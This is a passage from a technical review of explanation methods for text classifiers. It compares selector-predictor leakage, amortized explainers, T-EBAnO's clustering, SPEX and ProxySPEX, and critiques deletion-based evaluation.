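Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove a general version of this. If the input fully determines the class and there are no more classes than input features, then the best solution for a jointly trained selector and predictor keeps at most one feature, provided that every extra feature adds a penalty. The proof counts the signals available to the selector. With $D$ words, there are $D$ ways to keep one word and one way to keep none, which gives $D + 1$ signals, enough for $D$ classes or fewer. The selector can also signal how uncertain it is, because the predictor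 can attach a different probability to each signal. For a text of 20 words, there are 21 signals if the selector keeps at most one word and 211 if it keeps at most two.

This can happen in practice. L2X, a jointly trained explainer, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from one pixel per image. Jethani and colleagues checked whether those pixels carried any information about the digit by training a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images with each pixel hidden at random with probability one half. Because the hiding was random, the pattern of visible pixels was unrelated to the digit, so the evaluator could not learn a code from it. Given only the pixels L2X selected, EVAL-X was 11.4% accurate, hardly better than guessing among ten digits. In the film example, "the" would appear equally often in the positive and negative reviews used to train such an evaluator, so from that word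 alone it would give each class a probability of 0.5.

Their remedy, REAL-X, keeps the trained selector but trains the predictor on random subsets of features, like the evaluator. The selector then has to find features that are informative to a predictor that has not learned a code from the selector's choices. They also built BASE-X, which uses the same optimization as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor jointly, so that any difference between the two methods comes from the joint training.

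| Explainer | Training of its predictor | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | Jointly with the selector | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | Jointly with the selector | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | Jointly with the selector | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | On random subsets | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X is strong evidence that the problem is joint training, and that a selector trained without it can do well. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods on 50 chest X-rays and put REAL-X first nearly every time, with an average rank of 1.08 against 2.29 for the next best.

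Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. If troponin is high, a heart scan best predicts survival, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A joint selector can keep the scan for one patient and the X-ray for another. The predictor can use this choice to infer which case applies, so the selector can leave troponin out and select fewer features. In three artificial datasets with a switch of this kind, REAL-X always selected the switching feature, while the joint methods selected it 24% to 62% of the time. But REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7% of its choices on one dataset, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

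None of these experiments used text, and the beer reviews suggest that training doesn't always produce such a code. The reviews averaged about 145 words, so the choice of a single word could have signalled a rating with more precision than necessary. Lei and colleagues' generator kept about 20 words for the appearance rating, nearly all from sentences about appearance. It can't have been using a one-word code, although the position or length of its selections may still have passed on some information.

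### Deciding first and selecting afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for such leaks in text classifiers. They describe a selector that keeps commas for one class and full stops for another, much like the "the" and "film" example. They trained a new classifier to predict a system's decision from the pattern of kept and dropped positions, without access to the words. For the system of Lei and colleagues, its predictions were correct 69.1% of the time on film reviews (chance is 50%) and 41.4% on news topics (chance is 25%). On a collection of medical evidence, they were no better than chance.

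These results show that the pattern contains information about the decision, but as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, they don't prove that the predictor uses it. Some of the information could have a harmless cause, for example if favourable reviewers tend to give their verdict in the last sentence and critical ones in the first. Still, nothing in the training prevents the predictor from using the pattern, so a user can't be sure that the kept words mattered for their meaning.

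The same test on FRESH, which trains its selector before its predictor, mostly found a smaller leak, but the leak didn't disappear. The results were 54.2% on film reviews and 35.4% on news topics. Training the two separately therefore isn't enough if the predictor still learns from the selector's output, because it can pick up any code in that output. REAL-X avoids this because its predictor learns from random subsets.

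An explanation can also mislead without any code between the selector and the predictor. In an invented example from Jacovi and Goldberg, a reviewer praises a film about the history of Iran and is "disappointed" only that it is short. The selector predicts "negative" because it has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. It then passes only "disappointed" to the predictor, perhaps because its training rewarded selections that resemble those of human annotators. From that word, the predictor outputs "negative". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the result, but the explanation omits the country.

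This is harder to notice than a stray comma because the selected word looks reasonable. EVAL-X might not detect it either, since "disappointed" on its own suggests a negative review. Changing or deleting "Iran" in the full text and running the whole system again would reveal it. T-EBAnO performs this kind of test, but it would find "Iran" only if the word belonged to a group whose deletion had a large effect.

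Restricting the predictor to an extract can also reduce its accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg compiled the increases in error for such systems relative to similar models that read the full text. The increase for Lei and colleagues' system was 22% on IMDB film reviews and 38% on beer reviews, but comparisons between systems are unreliable because their network designs differ.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The predictor first classifies the full text, a selector then looks for words that support that decision, and the same predictor checks that it reaches the same decision from those words alone. Because the predictor has already made its decision, the selector can't influence it, and they conclude that this makes hidden codes impossible. However, checking only that the labels match is too weak to guarantee a useful explanation. In a task with two classes, the predictor has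 to return one of them even for a single comma, so the comma would pass as support for whichever class the predictor gives it. Comparing probabilities as well as labels would make the check stricter.

The policy from *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* already works largely in this order. The predictor classifies the full review first and never changes, so it can't learn a code from the policy. The leakage proof therefore doesn't apply to this policy. It also doesn't apply to the autoencoder of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, which only supplies sentences to a fixed model. Of the three explainers that Ventura and colleagues criticize, only the one by Lei and colleagues has a structure that allows this kind of leak.

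### Explainers that imitate a slower method

Some learned explainers leave the predictor unchanged and train on the output of another explanation method, such as SHAP credits. They can then estimate the credits for a new text in one step. Researchers call them amortized explainers because the computation used in training is spread over all later explanations. One version for text uses a linear formula to turn the predictor's own vector for each token into a credit, so it also combines training with the predictor's internal representations.

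Amortized explainers can be wrong on individual texts. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) shows a lukewarm restaurant review that a BERT classifier labelled negative. A careful SHAP calculation gave weight to "not amazing", but the amortized explainer missed this phrase and picked out "Better than", from a sentence saying the pizza was better than at most chains. A user who saw only the quick explanation would have had no reason to doubt it.

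Their method tries to detect such cases and spend more computation on them. One detector trains 20 copies of the explainer from different random starting points and measures how much they disagree. Another is a network that learns to predict the explainer's error. If the expected error is low, the user gets the quick explanation. Otherwise the method also estimates the credits by sampling, and returns a weighted mixture

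$$\lambda \times \text{quick estimate} + (1 - \lambda) \times \text{sampled estimate}$$

It chooses $\lambda$ separately for each level of expected error, using texts set aside for this purpose. In the restaurant example, the mean squared error relative to the careful calculation fell from 0.31 to 0.07.

The detectors worked well on two text classifiers. For restaurant reviews, the quick explanations had an average error of 0.11 overall and below 0.07 in the half that the detector rated most reliable. For toxic text, the errors were 0.032 and 0.007. Mixing the quick and sampled estimates worked better than switching to the sampled one. On the toxicity data, the sampled estimates were worse on average than the quick ones, so switching increased the error while mixing reduced it.

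The detectors answer the objection that a learned explainer is unreliable well, because they warn the user when it is likely to fail. But they make the objection about complexity harder to answer, since one detector needs 20 explainers and the other needs an additional network. "Error" here means distance from SHAP's credits, so if SHAP misrepresents the predictor on some text, an explainer that matches SHAP perfectly will misrepresent it too.

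### What similar vectors leave open

Leaving out the second model also has a drawback. The policy gets a reward for changing the output, so it learns to select words that matter together. K-means groups words without that signal, so its groups are useful only if the predictor tends to use words with similar vectors in the same way.

It does not have to do so. For example, a network could have two numbers for each word, add up the second numbers, and call the text positive if the total is above zero.

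| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 10 | 1 |
| dreadful | 10 | −1 |
| charming | 0 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0 |

The total is 1, so the text is positive. For four words, T-EBAnO would try only $K = 2$, and K-means would group "superb" with "dreadful" and "charming" with "Tuesday", because the first number varies much more than the second. Deleting "superb" and "dreadful" together leaves the total at 1, although deleting either alone would change it. Deleting "charming" and "Tuesday" lowers it to 0. T-EBAnO would therefore choose the group with "Tuesday" and report that "superb" and "dreadful" have no influence as a pair, although they are two of the three words that matter. If principal component analysis had first reduced the vectors to one number, it would have discarded almost all of the second number, which is the one the network uses.

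Real hidden vectors have hundreds of entries and may not behave this way. To support using late layers, Ventura and colleagues cite Ethayarajh (2019). *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* compared the language models BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, and found that their vectors depend more on context in the higher layers. This is a reason to expect late layers to distinguish "bad" in "not bad" from "bad" in "a bad film", though it doesn't show that the classifier uses those distinctions. Ethayarajh also found that the vectors crowd into a narrow cone instead of pointing in all directions, so even unrelated words can have very similar vectors.

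The cone is less of a problem for MLWE than it first appears, because it affects similarity measured by the angle between two vectors, and K-means uses the distance between them. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles. Adding 100 to every entry gives (101, 100) and (100, 101), which are only about half a degree apart, but the distance between them is unchanged. The part of the cone that comes from an offset shared by all the vectors therefore does not affect K-means.

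A few very large entries are more troublesome. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a handful of entries can dominate measures of similarity in models such as BERT and GPT-2, and that these weren't the ones that mattered most to the model's behaviour. An entry that is equally large for every word would again make no difference to K-means, but one that varies widely from word to word would have a large effect, and principal component analysis would preserve that variation. Rescaling every entry to the same spread before clustering would reduce the problem.

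The lookup table of the toxicity LSTM may have a related weakness. The erasure paper examined GloVe vectors with 50 entries and found that one entry dominated the decisions of small networks on almost every task tested. When the researchers removed that entry and retrained the networks, another became dominant. The sizes of both entries correlated with how common a word is ($R^2$ of 0.55 and 0.27), and retraining without either of them didn't reduce accuracy. If the 300-entry version has similar entries and they vary enough, K-means could partly be sorting a comment's words into common and rare ones, which would be a poor guide to toxicity.

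T-EBAnO's deletion step limits the damage from these problems because it measures each group's effect on the output. Poor geometry can still add words like "Tuesday" to a group, or split up words that matter together so that no deletion reveals their effect. It therefore usually makes the explanation too long or incomplete, which is a milder fault than a selection that merely encodes the answer.

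### Which objections survive

Ventura and colleagues object that Lei and colleagues' system uses a separate model, which leaves the user unsure what to believe. The stronger objections are that the system can't explain an existing classifier and that its selections may reveal the label without revealing the reasons for it. REAL-X largely prevents this leak while keeping a trained selector, but it also trains its own predictor.

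Only the practical part of the objection applies to the deletion policy. The policy has to be trained, and a badly trained one will delete more words than necessary. But anyone can check whether removing the selected words flips the label by running the original predictor once without them. The word groups that T-EBAnO finds with K-means can be checked in the same way, because the test uses the same fixed predictor whether or not the method that chose the words was trained.

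The autoencoder is harder to judge. It makes explanations more opaque, because a user can't easily tell whether an unchanged output means that a word was unimportant or that the autoencoder replaced it with a synonym. Listing the variants would help but give users more to read. The autoencoder may, however, avoid the broken sentences that T-EBAnO's deletions can produce. Later methods use language models to fill in replacement words for the same reason.

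The claim that explanations are more reliable without a trained explainer is therefore too broad. It is well supported when the explainer and the predictor are trained together. When the predictor is fixed, a trained component can still be wasted effort or work badly, but a direct test on the predictor can expose many of its mistakes. Probes have a similar problem, since a probe may learn a property that the predictor never uses. With a fixed predictor, T-EBAnO's advantage is mostly convenience, since it needs no training corpus and a user can apply it to a single text straight away. Experiments are needed to tell whether its groups are also better than those a trained search would find, and the vectors' geometry gives some reason to doubt that they are.

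## Measurements of search size and running time

K-means leaves few groups of words to test, whether or not it finds the best ones. Each deletion takes one run of the predictor, so the number of runs measures the size of the search.

### Counting the deletions

A text of 100 words contains $2^{100} - 1$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, non-empty sets of words, and any of them could be the best explanation. T-EBAnO divides the text into 2 groups, then 3, and so on up to 10. Deleting each group once takes 2 + 3 + … + 10 = 54 runs of the classifier. Merging adds a run for every pair of groups in the same partition, from 1 pair with 2 groups to 45 pairs with 10 groups. These 165 extra runs bring the total to 219.

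If $m$ is the largest number of groups, which is about $\sqrt{n}$ for a text of $n$ words, then

$$\text{single groups} = \frac{m(m+1)}{2} - 1 \approx \frac{n}{2}, \qquad \text{pairs} = \frac{(m+1)\,m\,(m-1)}{6} \approx \frac{n^{1.5}}{6}$$

Explaining a 400-word text takes 209 single deletions and 1,330 pair deletions. With four times as many words, the single deletions increase about fourfold and the pairs eightfold, so merging accounts for most of the computation for a long text. T-EBAnO wastes some of these runs because the only pair at $K = 2$ is the whole text and K-means can produce the same group in several partitions.

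Comparing against $10^{30}$ runs overstates the reduction, because no practical method tries every subset. Deleting 100 words one at a time takes 100 runs, and deleting every pair takes 4,950. The 219 runs still compare well with these, because many of the deletions remove larger groups of words that the predictor may use together.

However, T-EBAnO never tests a decisive set of words if K-means scatters it. Suppose a review calls a film "awful", "clumsy" and "overlong", and any one of these words is enough for a negative label, so only a deletion that removes all three will change the label. If K-means splits the words between the two groups at $K = 2$, and puts them in three different groups in every partition from $K = 3$ upwards, then deleting one or two groups never removes all three without removing the whole text. Every group would score close to zero, and a user might conclude that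 no particular words mattered. Testing triples of groups would find the set, but it would add 330 runs for a 100-word text, and the number of triples grows as $n^2/24$.

### Comparison with random groups

Ventura and colleagues tested whether K-means does better than random selection on 512 film reviews from IMDB and 512 short news items on four topics from AG News. BERT was the predictor for both. For each text, the random method drew five groups of one word, five groups of two words, and so on up to 80% of the text. It then chose the group with the best feature informative score, as MLWE does.

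Deleting a random group had little effect on average, with a mean nPIR of 0.10 on IMDB and 0.07 on AG News. But with so many groups, some scored highly by luck, so the researchers compared the sizes of the chosen groups with an nPIR of at least 0.9. Three quarters of MLWE's groups covered less than 35% of the tokens on IMDB and less than 50% on AG News. For random groups, the corresponding figures were 55% and 70%.

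Random groups have to be large because a small one is unlikely to contain all the words that matter. If a prediction depends on two words out of 100, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of five random groups of 20 words contains both. With groups of 55 words, the chance is 83%. MLWE's smaller groups are therefore good evidence that grouping words by vector similarity helps to bring influential words together. The comparison would be stronger if Ventura and colleagues had reported for how many texts each method found a group above 0.9. If the random method reached 0.9 on more of the difficult texts, which require deleting many words, its groups would look larger for that reason alone.

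MLWE was also faster, at 35 seconds per text on IMDB compared with 215 for the random method, and 10 seconds compared with 46 on AG News. These times are weak evidence about K-means, because the researchers deliberately gave the random method more groups to test. The random method tested about 460 groups per review, which implies an average length of around 115 tokens. At that length, MLWE needs 54 deletions, or 219 with merging. Ventura and colleagues put the difference at five times or more, which matches these counts only if merged pairs are excluded. A random search with the same number of deletions as MLWE would probably take about as long, or slightly less because it skips the clustering.

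Beating random groups also doesn't show that the vectors have to come from the predictor. K-means might do as well with public word vectors, which would also tend to put "awful" near "bad". Dividing the text into blocks of consecutive words might work too, because it would often keep phrases such as "not bad" together. T-EBAnO's sentence groups divide a text by position and did much worse than MLWE in the merging experiment, but a five-sentence review has only five such groups, and MLWE tries many more. A fairer test would use the same values of $K$ for all the methods and change only the input to K-means. Clustering the vectors from BERT's lookup table, before any self-attention, would show how much the later layers contribute.

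### Times against LIME and SHAP

In another experiment, Ventura and colleagues timed T-EBAnO's MLWE step against LIME and SHAP on two newly trained BERT classifiers, using one CPU and no GPU. They set LIME to make 5,000 altered copies of each text. For SHAP, they used the Partition Explainer, which assigns credit to nested blocks of text and then divides that credit among the words.

| Method | Mean time on IMDB | Mean time on AG News |
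|---|---|---|
| T-EBAnO (MLWE) | 38 s | 4 s |
| LIME | 304 s (8 times as long) | 239 s (60 times as long) |
| SHAP | 484 s (13 times as long) | 16 s (4 times as long) |

T-EBAnO was 4 to 60 times faster in the four comparisons. The paper describes it as faster by "approximately from 1 to 2 orders of magnitude", which would mean 10 to 100 times, but only two of the four ratios are in that range. The other two are 8, for LIME on IMDB, and 4, for SHAP on AG News.

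The comparison with LIME depends heavily on LIME's use of 5,000 copies of each text. LIME makes the same number for a short news item as for a long review, whereas T-EBAnO makes fewer deletions when the text is short, and this explains most of the 60-fold difference on AG News. If LIME's time is proportional to the number of copies, it would match T-EBAnO's 38 seconds on IMDB with about 625 copies and its 4 seconds on AG News with about 84. LIME's explanations would probably be less stable with so few copies, but the experiment used only one setting and so did not measure how much accuracy LIME would lose. T-EBAnO's speed did not make it worse on the experiment's own measure, since its selected words lowered the predicted probability more than LIME's or SHAP's did.

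A graphics processor could narrow the gap in running time because it can process many altered copies of a text at once. The number of predictor runs would be a better basis for comparison because it doesn't depend on the hardware, but the paper gives only times.

### SPEX

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) also reduce the search, but without reading hidden vectors. In *SPEX*, they assume that only a few sets of words have a sizeable joint effect on the output, and that most of these sets contain at most five words. Their method, Spectral Explainer, finds the sets by replacing words with a placeholder and recording how the output changes. It needs only the outputs, so it works on large language models whose internals are private.

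The method writes the output $f(S)$, for a text in which only the words in $S$ remain, as a sum over all possible sets of words $T$:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T)$$

The coefficient $F(T)$ is added when an even number of the words in $T$ remain and subtracted when the number is odd. With the invented probabilities given earlier for "The film was not bad at all", the coefficients are 0.45 for the empty set, −0.15 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 0.2 for the pair. When both words are present, the sum is 0.45 + 0.15 − 0 + 0.2 = 0.8, which is the probability for the full sentence. The pair's coefficient is a quarter of the joint effect of 0.8 calculated earlier.

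A 100-word text has $2^{100}$ coefficients, but far fewer runs of the classifier are enough if nearly all the coefficients are close to zero. SPEX uses masks, each a choice of which words to hide, in families of 256. The 256 outputs from one family give 256 totals, each the sum of a different batch of coefficients. When large coefficients are rare, most batches contain at most one of them.

To find which words a large coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the family about 40 times, each time switching a fixed selection of words between hidden and visible. The coefficient changes sign whenever the switch affects an odd number of its words, so the sequence of signs identifies those words. Kang and colleagues take the selections from an error-correcting code so that the method can tolerate some wrong signs. Once SPEX has identified a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the totals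 in the other families, which may reveal another, and searches again.

With three families, a text of 93 to 215 words takes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 runs. The number of runs grows slowly with length and reaches 43,008 for texts of 974 to 1,992 words. Methods that list every possible interaction usually stop at around 20 inputs, because even 100 words contain about 79 million sets of up to five words.

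Kang and colleagues used $R^2$ to measure how well the recovered coefficients predict the output when random words are hidden. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On film reviews of 64 to 127 words, SPEX scored 0.87 and LIME 0.66. On reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, the scores were 0.71 and 0.59. These tests used the standard DistilBERT, which reads at most 512 tokens, so if the longest reviews were cut off at that limit, many of their words could not have affected the output. The results for a Llama model answering questions about passages of 512 to 1,023 words are better evidence that SPEX can handle long inputs, though its advantage there was smaller, at 0.55 compared with 0.46. The measure puts LIME at some disadvantage, because random masks hide about half the words and LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original.

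The extra runs can reveal joint effects between words. In one of their examples, they gave GPT-4o mini, a language model from OpenAI, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model wrongly rejected "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative joint effect between these two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

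### Fewer runs with ProxySPEX

Running a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of runs in *ProxySPEX* by assuming that when a set of words has a large coefficient, smaller sets of the same words usually do too. On film reviews and image captions, they took the sets with the largest coefficients and removed one input at a time. On average, more than 80% of the resulting sets also had coefficients among the largest.

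ProxySPEX hides words at random and fits gradient-boosted trees to the resulting outputs. These are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, and they are good at finding sets that build up one word at a time. The method then calculates the trees' coefficients exactly and keeps the largest; about 200 are usually enough. Like LIME, it fits a new surrogate for each text, but its surrogate has 500 to 5,000 trees and is much bigger than a linear model.

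Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX matches SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs. Their tests used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ runs for $n$ inputs. The following table shows these numbers of runs for two input lengths.

| Method | Runs for 100 words | Runs for 400 words |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting each word | 100 | 400 |
| T-EBAnO, single groups | 54 | 209 |
| T-EBAnO with merged pairs | 219 | 1,539 |
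| LIME, as Ventura and colleagues set it | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| SPEX, main setting | 31,488 | 35,328 |
| SPEX, smallest setting | 1,968 | 2,208 |
| ProxySPEX | about 1,300 to 5,300 | about 6,900 to 27,700 |

Running time falls by less than the number of runs, because fitting the trees also takes time. ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX on DistilBERT and five times as fast on CLIP, a larger model for images and text. The smallest setting of SPEX in the table takes little computation, but Butler and colleagues found that SPEX often did no better than a simple linear surrogate when it had few runs.

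T-EBAnO still needs much less computation than SPEX or ProxySPEX. LIME took 304 seconds for 5,000 copies, or about 0.06 seconds per run. At that speed, 219 runs would take 13 seconds and 31,488 would take 32 minutes. With the extra computation, SPEX and ProxySPEX can find joint effects even between words with very different hidden vectors, and distinguish them from the words' separate effects.

All three methods save runs by assuming something about the predictor. SPEX fails if many sets of words matter, and ProxySPEX does worse if large sets matter without their smaller parts. In the "not bad" example, only "not" has its own coefficient, so even this simple pair only half fits ProxySPEX's assumption. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found in experiments on language models that the vast majority of interactions were close to zero, which supports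 SPEX's assumption. However, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

Combining SPEX with T-EBAnO might work better than using either alone. Kang and colleagues leave the use of a model's internal structure to future work, and T-EBAnO's groups would be an obvious place to start. If a 100-word text is divided into ten groups, running the model on all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations is enough to calculate all the groups' joint effects exactly. A 400-word text with twenty groups would need over a million runs, so SPEX would have to search for the important combinations. Neither approach could separate words that K-means had put in the same group.

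## Deletion experiments against LIME and SHAP

A small search is useful only if it finds words that matter to the predictor. Ventura and colleagues support their claim of greater precision with two kinds of deletion result. First, they count the texts in which at least one group has an nPIR of 0.5 or more. Second, they compare the effect of deleting MLWE's words with that of deleting the words LIME and SHAP rank highest.

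### How often a group has a strong effect

The counts cover 400 IMDB film reviews, which BERT classified, and 2,250 online comments, about half of them toxic, which the LSTM classified.

| Groups | Reviews, single groups | Reviews, with pairs | Toxic comments, with pairs | Clean comments, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 33% | 70% | 98% | 8% |
| Sentences | 22% | 30% | 76% | 2% |
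| MLWE | 75% | 86% | 98% | 12% |
| Any of the three | 80% | 90% | 99% | 15% |

MLWE does best on film reviews, but it also tests far more groups of words. Parts of speech give at most five groups and ten pairs of groups per review, while MLWE tests 104 groups and 455 pairs on a 200-word review. MLWE would therefore pass the threshold more often even if its groups were no better. On toxic comments, where it uses only the lookup table's general-purpose vectors, it ties with parts of speech.

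All the methods do badly on clean comments, probably because deleting words from a harmless sentence nearly always leaves another harmless sentence, so the predicted probability hardly moves. If the LSTM gives "See you at the meeting on Tuesday" a 0.99 probability of being clean, a group of words reaches an nPIR of 0.5 only if deleting it lowers that probability to about 0.56. Exceptions, such as deleting "not" from "you are not an idiot", are rare.

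The LSTM labels the comment clean because it contains no insults, and no word in the text corresponds to that absence. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, describe this as a basic limitation of explanations that score the words in a text, so it affects LIME and SHAP too. A user could add an insult and watch the toxicity score rise, but that would reveal more about the insult than about the original comment.

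### Influence against length

A group can pass the 0.5 threshold by covering most of the text, so the counts alone are weak evidence of precision. Ventura and colleagues also measured how long the groups were. The feature informative score rewards both influence and brevity, with two weights that add up to 1, and they varied these weights while explaining BERT's predictions on 512 AG News items.

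| Weight on influence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean nPIR | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Mean share of tokens | 11% | 15% | 21% | 24% | 25% | 29% | 31% |

Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.4 adds ten percentage points of text and increases the mean nPIR by 0.23. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 adds another ten points but increases the mean nPIR by only 0.10. Ventura and colleagues use 0.6 but concede that no weight is clearly best. They also consider 0.4 a good choice for short explanations.

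At the default weight, MLWE marks about ten words in a 40-word news item. An nPIR of 0.61 corresponds to a fall in the original topic's probability from 0.99 to about 0.42, so BERT often still gives that topic a substantial probability with a quarter of the words gone. This may be because news items often contain redundant evidence, such as a team, a score and a league in a football report. The experiment didn't measure how few words would have been enough, so it doesn't show whether marking ten is precise.

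### Deleting equal shares of the text

The comparison with LIME and SHAP is more direct evidence. It used the same two BERT classifiers as the timing experiment, with accuracies of 93% on IMDB and 95% on AG News. MLWE marked about 20% of the tokens in a film review on average, so Ventura and colleagues also deleted the 20% of tokens that LIME and SHAP ranked highest. On AG News the share was 30%. The table gives the average fall in the probability of the original label.

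| Method | IMDB, 20% of tokens | AG News, 30% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MLWE | 71% | 75% |
| LIME | 48% | 60% |
| SHAP | 59% | 61% |

MLWE leads by 12 to 23 points on IMDB and by about 15 on AG News. This is good evidence that the words it marks affect BERT's predictions, but it is weaker evidence that MLWE marks better words than LIME and SHAP do, because the set-up favoured MLWE.

One of MLWE's advantages was that its groups could vary in size around an average of 20% of the text, whereas the researchers deleted a fixed 20% of every review for LIME and SHAP. Suppose reversing BERT's label takes 5 words in one 100-word review and 35 in another. MLWE could mark 5 words in the first and 35 in the second, an average of 20, and deleting them would reverse both labels. Deleting the top 20 words from each review would reverse only the first, even if the ranking were perfect. MLWE's groups do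 vary this much, since a quarter of its most influential groups on IMDB covered at least 35% of the text in the earlier comparison with random groups. Deleting the same number of words from each review for all three methods would have removed this advantage.

The comparison also doesn't test whether groups of words explain a prediction better than single words, because the version of SHAP in the experiment, the Partition Explainer, also uses groups. MLWE differs from it in several ways, including how it forms groups, scores them and chooses the final words. Any of these differences could account for MLWE's lead.

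### Choosing and judging by the same score

A more serious objection is that the test is circular. MLWE favors groups of words whose deletion greatly lowers the probability, and Ventura and colleagues then judge it by the same drop. Neither LIME nor SHAP searches for the 20% of words whose joint deletion would lower the probability most, so a method that does should outperform them.

Zhou and Shah show that ranking words by the effect of deleting each one alone gets a perfect score of 1.000 on a measure that compares a ranking with the effects of single deletions. The ranking and the measure are the same calculation, so the score is no evidence that the ranking is good.

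They then built an explainer that directly maximizes two widely used deletion scores. One is comprehensiveness, the average fall in the output $f$ as the words disappear in order of importance:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[f(x) - f(x^{(l)})\right]$$

Here $L$ is the number of words and $x^{(l)}$ is the text without its $l$ most important words. For example, if the output for a three-word text goes from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the falls from the original output are 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the score is their average, 0.525. A poor ranking that puts the decisive word last might give 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.1, for a score of about 0.24. The other score, sufficiency, is the average gap between the original output and the output as words are added to an empty text, most important first, so lower is better.

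Their explainer uses beam search, building a ranking one word at a time and keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. They tested it on a sentiment classifier, using film-review sentences that averaged 19 words.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Words deleted before the label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.2% |
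| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 28.1% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 36.1% |
| Deleting each word alone | 0.509 | 0.040 | 40.6% |
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 | 72.3% |

Beam search outperforms LIME and SHAP without using hidden vectors. Even when it kept only the single best partial ranking, it scored 0.717 on comprehensiveness and took 0.38 seconds, compared with 4.75 seconds for LIME. MLWE's lead over LIME and SHAP therefore doesn't show that using hidden vectors made the difference, because searching for deletions that cause a large fall in the predicted probability can produce such a lead on its own.

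Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reached a similar result when they limited every method to about 1,000 passes through the classifier. Their best search starts from ten random sets of words, tries small changes to each and keeps the changes that improve the score. It beat LIME by up to 20.8 points on comprehensiveness. A simpler search, which tries random sets and keeps the best one, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

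The earlier comparison with random groups was fairer in this respect. Both methods used the same selection rule, so that rule alone can't explain why MLWE's groups were smaller. A local search like the one in Hase and colleagues would be a stronger baseline, since it improves its groups as it searches.

Despite this circularity, an explainer that maximizes a deletion score may find the right words. Zhou and Shah checked whether theirs had merely exploited the score. One check is the last column of the table, which reports a measure the search didn't optimize. They also built a test with a known answer by giving the sentences random labels, inserting a word such as "terrible" or "excellent" that revealed the label, and training a classifier on the result. Beam search, LIME and single-word deletion all ranked the inserted word first.

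Tests with planted sentences gave mixed results. When both classes had a planted sentence, an average of 67% of beam search's top-ranked words came from it, and 72% of LIME's. When only one class had one, the averages were 92% for beam search and 84% for LIME. Choosing words by their deletion score seems a reasonable way to explain a classifier, but the size of the win on that score exaggerates how much better the explanation is. A useful check for MLWE would be to keep only the marked words and see whether BERT still assigns the same label.

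### Text unlike the training data

Deletion also produces text that the predictor was not trained on. In T-EBAnO's results on CoLA, a collection of sentences that people judged grammatically acceptable or unacceptable, ALBERT labelled "Both workers will wear carnations" acceptable. Deleting MLWE's group changed the label to unacceptable, with an nPIR of 0.744. But deleting words from a correct sentence often makes it incorrect, so ALBERT may have classified the remaining fragment correctly. The high nPIR is therefore little evidence that those words had a special role. In sentiment classification, it is harder to separate the damage to the grammar from the loss of the evidence.

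In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured a similar effect in images. Their network classified 76.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with a constant colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, and the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

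Hooker and colleagues' test, ROAR (remove and retrain), compares explanation methods. It removes the features that a method ranks highest from both the training and test data, trains new networks and measures their accuracy. A bigger drop means the method found more of the useful information. In an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, Hooker and colleagues deliberately ranked the useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this bad ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 useless features were removed.

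ROAR has its own drawbacks. It scores a method over a whole dataset, so it can't check a single explanation. It also tests a retrained network instead of the one that needs explaining. If the original predictor relied on "awful", a new one trained without that word may learn to rely on "boring", and its accuracy may hardly fall. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's scores. ROAR is therefore better used alongside a deletion test than in place of one.

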